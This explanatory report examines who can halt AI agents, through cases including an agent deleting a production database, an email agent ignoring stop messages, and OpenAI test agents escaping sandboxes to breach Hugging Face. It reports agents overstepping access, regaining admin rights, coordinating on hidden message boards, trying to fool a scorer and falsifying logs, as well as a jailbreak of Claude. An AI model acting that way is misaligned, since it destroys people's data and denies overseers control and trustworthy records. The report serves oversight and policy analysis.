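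Crane also published what he called the agent's written confession. The Verge advises caution about details from the chatbot itself, since a model's explanation of its own actions may be wrong.

Nobody could have halted that run in time. Someone watching the screen would have had nine seconds to read the command, work out that the volume held live data and react. Even then, ending the agent's process would probably not have cancelled a request that Railway had already accepted.

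The real opportunities to prevent the loss came earlier. PocketOS could have issued only tokens that could not delete anything, and Cursor could have held every deletion until a person confirmed it. Railway had the last chance, but like the service that holds the heating supplier's records, it received a valid credential and an order that any customer may give. It could still have kept the volume for a day or two before permanently erasing it.

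The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS recovered the data. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive with helping to restore it within an hour of joining the public discussion of Crane's post. If that is right, much of the delay was the time it took to get the attention of someone who could help.

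In February 2026, Summer Yue could not use her phone to stop an AI agent running on her Mac mini. Yue directs Meta's work on alignment, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. The agent, OpenClaw, was open source and took instructions by text message. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's messages on his blog. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting emails, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it, as she recounted in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's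 *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

Yue noticed the problem, had full authority over her own mailbox and decided at once to stop the agent, but she had no way to do so from where she was. Her messages were added to the conversation as more text for the model, and the harness kept carrying out the model's commands. According to 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, commenters told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If so, her messages may have failed because they contained other words. People in a hurry rarely remember exact wording, so a button would have been safer.

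Her email service could also have cut off the agent, and she might have been able to revoke its access in her account settings. The model provider could have stopped responding to the agent's requests, but nobody there had a reason to check on it because tidying an old inbox is ordinary work.

Yue traced the failure to compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to make room for more. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost. The NCSC warned of this problem in its August 2026 advice. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions during long tasks but tells firms not to rely on prompts alone. In Yue's case, a technical control could have limited the agent to read-only access to the mailbox until she had approved a list.

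### How a firm halts a run from outside the agent

Suppose the heating supplier rebuilds its overnight job so that the harness can no longer reach the customer records directly. Every tool call now goes to a gateway, a program on a separate server that the agent cannot alter. An address change takes four steps:

1. The harness sends the request to the gateway under an identity that belongs to this agent and to nobody else.
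2. The gateway looks up that identity in an inventory of running agents, which lists each agent's owner, purpose, permissions and status.
3. If the agent is active and may edit addresses, the gateway adds the credential for the records and forwards the request. The agent never holds the credential.
4. The gateway records the request and the reply in a log that the agent cannot edit.

The NCSC recommends many of these components, though not this exact arrangement. According to Turner, it wants each agent to have a separate identity and named people or groups to be responsible for the agent's activity. It also suggests using proxies that insert credentials into requests without exposing them to the agent, and keeping logs that nobody can change afterwards.

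At 1:16 the on-call engineer changes the agent's status from "active" to "suspended", and the gateway blocks the next edit. She does not need to understand the harness or get the model to comply, and the call centre keeps its own access to the records. She can instead suspend only the agent's permission to write and leave the harness running.

That is enough if the gateway is the only way to reach the records. PocketOS's agent had a token that worked directly with Railway, and a gateway it could bypass would not have stopped it. The supplier therefore needs network rules that allow connections only to an approved list, in this case the gateway and the model. According to Turner, the NCSC recommends blocking by default where possible. If an agent needs wider internet access, a proxy can hold any connection outside the agreed boundaries until a person approves it. In an emergency, the engineer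 can use the same rules to cut the agent off from everything at once, including the model.

She should also revoke the credential, in case the agent or anyone else has obtained a copy. Revocation does not always work immediately. Some services check a token's signature and expiry date without asking the issuer, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. A short lifetime limits the damage:

*most wrong edits after a failed revocation = edits per minute × minutes until the credential expires*

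An agent making forty wrong edits a minute can enter 600 more wrong addresses if its credential expires in 15 minutes, and 11,360 if the credential stays valid for the 284 minutes until the invoices go out at six. The shorter lifetime makes the supplier's service less reliable, because a fault in the renewal system will also stop runs that are working correctly.

The inventory matters when there is more than one agent to stop. An agent may have started others to share the work, and an employee may have installed one without telling anybody. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed on the internet, many with default settings. The engineer cannot suspend an agent missing from her list, although the network rules may still block it. She should end the agent's processes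 last, after saving the logs, unless they are still doing damage she cannot otherwise prevent.

Several security companies sell "kill switches" for AI agents, but each product can stop only the agents and connections that a firm has routed through it.

A gateway makes a halt faster to carry out, and it can enforce fixed rules, such as no deletions without a second person's approval. It will not recognise a landlord's address, and it does not determine who may halt the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if the firm cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx compares an agent to a new user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, he argues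 that someone must be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting". The heating supplier lost most of its sixteen minutes to that kind of delay. The EU AI Act will oblige some deployers to suspend a dangerous system, but they will still need to decide in advance who can do so at night.

A firm can identify its own agents with entries in an internal table, but outsiders need something they can check for themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for this, including identifiers that link an agent to a responsible person or company, oversight layers that let somebody monitor and intervene, and rollbacks that undo an agent's actions. Rollbacks would have helped both PocketOS and the heating supplier more than a faster halt. However, they require the cooperation of the service where the agent acted, and they cannot undo some actions,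 such as mailing a letter.

### What commercial agents document

Many firms buy an agent instead of building one, so their controls depend on what the seller provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms that businesses use to build their own.

| Documented feature | Agents, out of 30 |
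|---|---:|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |
| A detailed trace of its actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit | 12 |
| Stable identifiers and network addresses that websites can verify | 7 |

The four products without a documented stop control are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The researchers used public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products, so an agent may have an undocumented stop control or may have gained one since. A stop command may also exist but fail when someone needs it, as Yue's experience with OpenClaw suggests. All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

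On some business platforms, a firm can stop one agent only by stopping every agent or withdrawing the whole deployment. Suppose the heating supplier uses such a platform, and a second agent on it books emergency boiler repairs. An engineer who noticed wrong addresses on a January night would have to stop the repair bookings too in order to stop the edits. She would probably wait for more evidence, and meanwhile the first agent might make thousands more edits.

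According to Staufer and colleagues, users also cannot easily steer or interrupt some browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, while they carry out a request. Five of the 30 agents have this limitation. Five, possibly including some of the same ones, offer a "watch mode" that lets users follow critical actions live.

When two companies each control part of an agent, as with HubSpot's Breeze, neither may be clearly responsible for what it does. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but a business can let an agent start automatically when data change and work in the background without approval. The business chooses the trigger and the permissions, while HubSpot chooses the model and builds the platform. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither company can fully see or control the other's part.

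Outsiders are even worse off. Six of the 30 agents in the index present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a website's owner may not know there is an agent to complain about. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm which company runs the agent but not necessarily which customer gave the instruction.

### How people supervise agents

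The best figures on supervision come from Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%, according to The Decoder.

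Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users check each step beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the NCSC's terms, users move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as they gain experience.

The explanation is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures. People who trust the agent may be the ones who keep using it, and experienced users may give it harder tasks that need more correction. Anthropic itself notes that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the default settings. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed. Most importantly, these users are mostly programmers at their keyboards, who can interrupt the agent when they see something odd, while the heating supplier's user was asleep.

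Asking users to approve each step also looks like a weak safeguard. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), an essay on confirmation prompts, cites Anthropic data in which users approved 97% of individual commands. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the rate at 93%. Both figures are second-hand and may be based on different prompts.

A high approval rate can mean that most commands deserve approval, rather than that people approve without reading. Either way, the few bad commands are easy to miss. In a later Anthropic study, users averaged 20 hours a week with Claude Code. If a prompt appeared every two minutes, a user would see 600 a week and, at a 97% approval rate, reject 18 of them. Few people could read the other 582 as carefully as those 18. A firm would probably get better decisions by asking users to approve a whole plan, and then to approve separately the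 few actions that nobody can undo.

### GTG-1002: a provider stops its own customers

A deploying firm's controls don't help when the people running the agent intend the harm. Stopping the agent is then left to the intended victims and the suppliers of the services that the attackers use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how the company stopped a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored it.

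Anthropic says its staff detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and opened an investigation. Over the next ten days they worked out how large the operation was and banned accounts as they identified them. They notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate and shared information with the authorities. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

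Anthropic had the means and the authority to halt the agents. The accounts were on its own service, so it could close them without a court order or the customers' consent. It could also compare the activity of several accounts across many targeted organisations, which no single target could do. Many of the requests resembled ordinary security testing when viewed individually.

An agent that can make several requests a second can do a lot in ten days. The attackers may not have had the full ten days, since Anthropic closed accounts during that time, but its report doesn't give the date of the first ban. There is a case for waiting, because closing the first account immediately warns the attackers, who may switch to accounts the provider hasn't found, and may make the victims harder to identify. But waiting also gives the attackers more time inside their targets' systems. A provider could reduce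 this conflict by notifying a target as soon as it has good evidence of an intrusion, then investigating the rest of the operation.

The bans ended the group's access to Claude through those accounts, but they could not invalidate stolen passwords or close any access the attackers had already gained to a victim's network. Only the victims could do that, so the notices to them were at least as important as the bans.

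Some security specialists doubted the account. Several objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that help other defenders look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. It reported that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including credentials that did not work.

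Most of these doubts concern how much the AI accomplished, not whether Anthropic closed the accounts. But the evidence for the detection, the ten-day timeline and the notices also comes from Anthropic alone, and the company has a commercial interest in seeming capable and vigilant. An outside body with access to the account records could have confirmed the timeline without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

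The work has since become routine. Anthropic published the report *Countering misuse of AI* in September 2026. A catalogue maintained by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE links it to 37 numbered groups.

### Where a provider's power ends

Anthropic also supplied the model that deleted PocketOS's database, but it was in a much weaker position to intervene. It could in principle have seen the request to delete a volume, but programmers make such requests every day for good reasons. As with the landlords' addresses, Anthropic lacked the crucial information, in this case that the volume held a live database and its backups. It also had only nine seconds to act, compared with ten days.

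A customer who loses access to one model may be able to switch to another. Nine of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index let the user choose between models from different providers, and seven have an open-source harness that a programmer can adapt. Banning a customer from a model therefore works best when the customer depends on that model or does not expect to lose access to it.

Most of the indexed agents from companies that don't develop their own models rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. With the market this concentrated, the three providers could warn each other about customers they had banned for attacks, which would make it harder for those customers to switch providers. They would need a way to correct mistakes, because a firm that one provider had banned wrongly could lose access to all three.

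Such an agreement would not work for an agent that uses an openly released model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. The operator has no account for the developer to close, and withdrawing the download does not affect existing copies. If the operator rents the computers, the cloud host can shut them down, but if the operator owns them, outsiders can only revoke the agent's credentials or block its network connections.

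A local model can be an advantage for a firm that wants to keep control of its own agent. At the top level of the NCSC's four-level scale for network restrictions, as Turner describes it, the agent has no external network access and the model runs locally. An agent in that environment can do little to anyone outside, but the model provider can no longer oversee it. If the same employees run the agent, keep its logs and hold the only stop control, nobody else will notice what they miss. The firm could keep the agent isolated and still give a separate team a live copy of the logs and the power to shut down the machine.

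## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026: who noticed and who stopped them

When its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and it had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products have. Most of the other agents that left their test environments in 2026 were also being tested rather than working for customers. They are still relevant to who can stop an agent, because they acted on live systems belonging to outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

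A company that tests its own model on its own computers is both the deploying firm and the model provider. It has the transcripts, the accounts and the ability to shut the agents down, all of which the heating supplier had to share with several other companies. Even so, OpenAI only stopped its agents six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI meant its agents to work separately from one another, with little or no internet access. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, agents were leaving one another messages on an internal service by the middle of May. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work used other people's credentials to create files on Hugging Face. This is the earliest case OpenAI has confirmed of its agents writing to an outside platform. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and noticed agents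 accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit known software weaknesses. They also saw the agents exchanging messages through the internal service. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The staff had the evidence and, as far as the report shows, the means to stop the run. They probably had trouble interpreting the evidence, because in a test of hacking ability, an alert about hacking looks like the test working. But a mistaken halt would only have delayed some results, whereas pausing a commercial agent interrupts a customer's business, so a company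 can stop tests on much weaker evidence.

A week later, the agents generated so much activity that the internal service failed. OpenAI investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. The company took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness and reported it to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

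OpenAI's own condition for restarting covered the software but not the agents' behaviour. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. Some of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the message board was in use, so rebuilding the service did not remove what the model had learned. As with Cruise's taxis, nobody outside the company had to agree that the problem was solved.

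### From the first intrusion to the last run

On 9 July, the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as a base. They first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, early on Saturday 11 July. The table counts from the entry into Hugging Face, because the company could not have detected anything in its own systems earlier. Counting the takeover as the first harmful act would move the start to 9 July. All times are in UTC.

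| Moment | When | Time since entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | |
| Hugging Face detects the intrusion | No later than Monday 13 July | Up to two and a half days |
| Last recorded action, after Hugging Face has cut network access | Monday 13 July, 14:14 | 57 hours 36 minutes |
| OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | Sunday 19 July, 17:37 | 8 days 13 hours |
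| OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | Monday 20 July | About 9 days |

The two companies' records give different times for when the agents had full control of an outside machine. Hugging Face found that they had it at 04:01 on 9 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, while OpenAI's table puts the first confirmed access of that kind at 11:34. The difference has little effect on the comparison, since both companies date the entry into Hugging Face to 11 July.

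OpenAI stopped the runs before it knew they had harmed Hugging Face. It did so after an alert about its own network, which agents had broken into again. If the later agents had not broken into OpenAI's network, the company might have taken even longer to stop the runs.

METR and Redwood Research, a research organisation that works on AI safety, sent three investigators to OpenAI after the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them stopped early on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face's last recorded action, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face's block therefore cannot fully explain why the attack ended.

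### What Hugging Face could see and stop

Hugging Face saw what the agents did on its servers but did not know whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion and that the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had found the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones.

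Hugging Face was late to connect the alerts that several of its security tools raised during the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nothing marked the alerts as serious enough or combined them. The agents carried out 7,677 of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions on that first Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

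Once Hugging Face understood what was happening, it cut network access, revoked the stolen credentials, fixed the weaknesses and rebuilt the affected machines, none of which required anyone's permission. Like the service that held the heating supplier's records, it could end the agents' access to its own systems but could not stop the runs, and it had no way to tell the agents' operator to stop them.

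Hugging Face could not immediately tell how far the agents had got. By OpenAI's count, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later report that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from the outside machine they had used as a base. Without those logs, it would have had to reconstruct the attack using only evidence from its own systems.

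Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to an openly released Chinese model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A provider that cannot tell a victim from an attacker will sometimes refuse the victim, so a firm that might need such help should install its own model or get a provider's approval before an incident.

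Modal, the cloud host, could presumably have shut down the application the agents were using. But it had little reason to intervene, because the application belonged to a customer and Modal's own platform was not compromised. Hugging Face also told law enforcement, which could not order anyone to stop the agents while their operator was unknown.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI learned about the intrusion from Hugging Face's public disclosure. On 17 July it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

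At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in the company's storage and took control of more of its machines. Three minutes before the halt began, an agent solved its assigned task.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already revoked two of them after the attack. Willison (2026) reconstructs this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Neither company could have connected the agents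 to the attack alone, because OpenAI ran the agents but the damage was at Hugging Face.

This is a strong argument for telling outsiders early. If Hugging Face had kept quiet until it knew who was responsible, OpenAI might have treated the credentials as a minor leak. If OpenAI had given its agents an identifier that outsiders could look up, as the NCSC recommended the following month, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on 13 July. But an identifier helps only if the agents cannot remove it, and these agents were already outside the routes OpenAI intended.

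After stopping the runs, OpenAI still needed to secure its systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had used keys and code left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, rebuild a cluster of machines and block the test from starting again. Even a company that owns the models and the computers can lack a complete list of what is running. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, but they found another copy on 29 July.

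### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its automated monitoring of what models write as they reason to training and tests of its most advanced models. The monitoring had previously focused on employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. A severe alert pages someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams can't rule out a false alarm within those 30 minutes, they must pause the activity.

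These limits can be checked against the events of 19 July. If the first alert had counted as severe, and both periods had run in full, the latest time for a pause would have been:

*12:03 + 30 minutes to notify + 30 minutes to decide = 13:03*

OpenAI's table dates the reading of the 956 secrets to 14:43 and lists every further intrusion that day as later. A one-hour limit would have prevented all of them if staff could have carried out the pause quickly.

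The new rule also requires responders to find a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they had to find a reason to stop it. An alert would not count as false just because the activity came from a hacking test. This reversal is probably the most important change, because the staff in June had looked at the right activity and still made the wrong decision.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an attack is easier to recognise in old records than among thousands of live runs. Several other measures were still in development in August, including a tool to stop every run of a certain type across the company and a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. The company was also still specifying who may pause an activity, notify outsiders and approve a restart.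 Under its plan, its own staff make all of these decisions, overseen by an internal safety group and a board committee, and no outsider has a right to halt a run.

A simpler trigger, one that did not require anyone to recognise an attack, might also have helped. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these 198 may be impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks or ended runs after a fixed amount of work without progress. Ending runs early would also stop some that were about to succeed, which matters in a test meant to find the limit of a model's ability.

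### What outsiders could confirm

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files during six days on its premises, so they could check what the agents did without relying on the company's summary. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Its handling of the incident was outside the scope, so the account of the June decision and the 19 July halt comes almost entirely from OpenAI. That account has some credibility because it is unflattering to the company, and Hugging Face's own findings support the part about the credentials.

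Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An overseer would have had to stop the run in either case.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified records of some of their own actions, although every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but the two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an overseer should not depend on a log that passes through a machine the agent controls. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate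 deception but could not rule it out.

It is uncertain how far the incident applies to commercial agents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack other systems to less than 1% of its level under the simpler instructions used in research. Customers' agents also normally run with filters against dangerous requests. But a company that tests many thousands of agents at once can see a rare behaviour hundreds of times.

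### Contractors and public testers

According to Dubach, OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face was separate from other incidents involving the contractor Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real companies in tests that involved Irregular, which assesses the security of AI models.

When a contractor sets up the test environment, it and the developer split the controls that OpenAI held alone. The contractor decides which addresses an agent can reach and can shut the environment down. The developer can stop serving the model, but it may not know which companies are supposed to be targets. If an agent contacts a real company, the developer may assume that the contractor has built an imitation of it, and the contractor may assume that the developer's safeguards will stop anything serious. The British law on driverless cars has a similar weakness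 when the developer and the operator are different firms. A contract for such tests should therefore name one party to watch every run, let either party stop a run without the other's consent, and specify who calls the affected company.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the agents itself 122 times in July 2026. Wijk and colleagues note that agents built by other companies have also set up improvised message boards, citing the institute's incident report on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber tests. Because the institute operated the runs, it did not have to ask a developer for the transcripts or for permission to stop. A public authority that runs the agents itself has both the means and the authority to halt them, a combination the California DMV lacked while Cruise's taxi was moving.

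The institute has that power because it runs the test, not because it is a public body. It loses the power when the developer runs the same model on its own computers, as OpenAI did. Running the test also means the institute itself needs monitoring, because if one of its agents reaches an outsider's system, the people who started the agent also have to notice the problem, stop the agent and report it.

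### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked the attack to its agents, and told the public a day later. The owners of other services waited longer to be told. On 28 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services and wrote that it would notify the services' owners directly, according to Forlini.

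In a much worse case, OpenAI's agents gained access in June 2026 to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September. The government therefore learned of it between 72 and 101 days after the access, and between 10 and 40 days after the discovery.

Most of the first delay occurred because the incident went undetected. During the second, OpenAI knew something that the portal's operator needed to know but had not yet told it. California gives a driverless taxi company 72 hours to pass on a police notice about a traffic violation, less than a third of the shortest possible delay here.

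Late notice can prolong the danger and lead to the loss of evidence. Suppose an agent enters a portal on 15 June and the portal's operator deletes access logs after 60 days, on 14 August. If the operator hears about the access in September, it can still close the weakness, but it may never be able to confirm which records the agent opened and would have to rely on the AI company's account. The October hearing on the case is a chance to ask what OpenAI knew on each day between the discovery and 10 September, and who decided when to tell the government.

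A company can report a suspected access first and the details later, as Hugging Face did on 16 July when it published what it knew while still working out whether customers were affected. Companies do have reasons to wait a little, since an early notice may be wrong or name the wrong system, and OpenAI needed a day's investigation before it could tell Hugging Face anything useful.

Companies may also fear the legal consequences. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The threat of prosecution could make companies test more carefully, but it could also make them slower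 to admit what their agents have done. A fixed deadline for reporting, with a larger penalty for failing to report than for the unauthorized access, would reduce the temptation to delay. Members of Congress responded to the incident with a bill on AI kill switches, but an authority can use a kill switch only if someone tells it that an agent needs stopping.

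## The US government: the suspension of two Claude models and the AI Kill Switch bill

On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The government used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad, because the United States has no law on halting AI systems. Several members of Congress have proposed one, most fully in the AI Kill Switch Act, but none of their bills had become law by the start of December 2026.

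### A warning on Thursday, a worldwide cut-off on Friday

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and divert those on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

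Amazon researchers found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, that is, to get around its safeguards with certain prompts. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, as the law professor Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Amazon still reported the finding to the government, and at least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

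| When (US Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls the Treasury secretary |
| Friday 12 June, 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls |
| 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
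| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The account of the 90-minute demand comes from an Anthropic source who spoke to Axios. Officials say they had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Willison (2026) recorded the time of the cut-off by running a program that called Fable 5 about once a minute until a call failed.

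The letter barred only foreign nationals, but that included people living in the United States, citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Officials had demanded this at one o'clock, although the letter did not order it.

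The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but it would have had to check the identities of a very large number of people in advance, in case the government issued such an order.

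### What each side knew about the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model, according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The government gave no details in its letter and had presented its evidence to Anthropic only verbally.

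Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report. In her view, the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system normally ask.

Anthropic's later and fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is slightly less favourable to the company because it adds that the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. But it also reports that every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from two other developers, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though outsiders with Amazon's report could repeat the test because customers can still use the other models.

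The government may have worried less about these vulnerabilities than about the safeguards as a whole, since a bypass had been found within two days of release. It was also concerned about foreign access. About two weeks earlier, it had threatened export controls after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use a Mythos model, according to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn that access without needing a threat. Nolan (2026) also lists Chinese access among the reported reasons for the June order.

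An export ban makes more sense as a response to foreign access than to a jailbreak, which an American could use just as easily. For the jailbreak, a halt of a day or two while both sides compared Fable 5 with other models would have been easier to defend than a halt of almost three weeks.

### How the models came back

On 12 June, nobody published a condition for restarting the models. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

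The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Those requests then go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

Anthropic made several commitments at the same time. It will give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, notify officials about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government tests. It is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The current proposal scores four things:

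- how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily others can find it.

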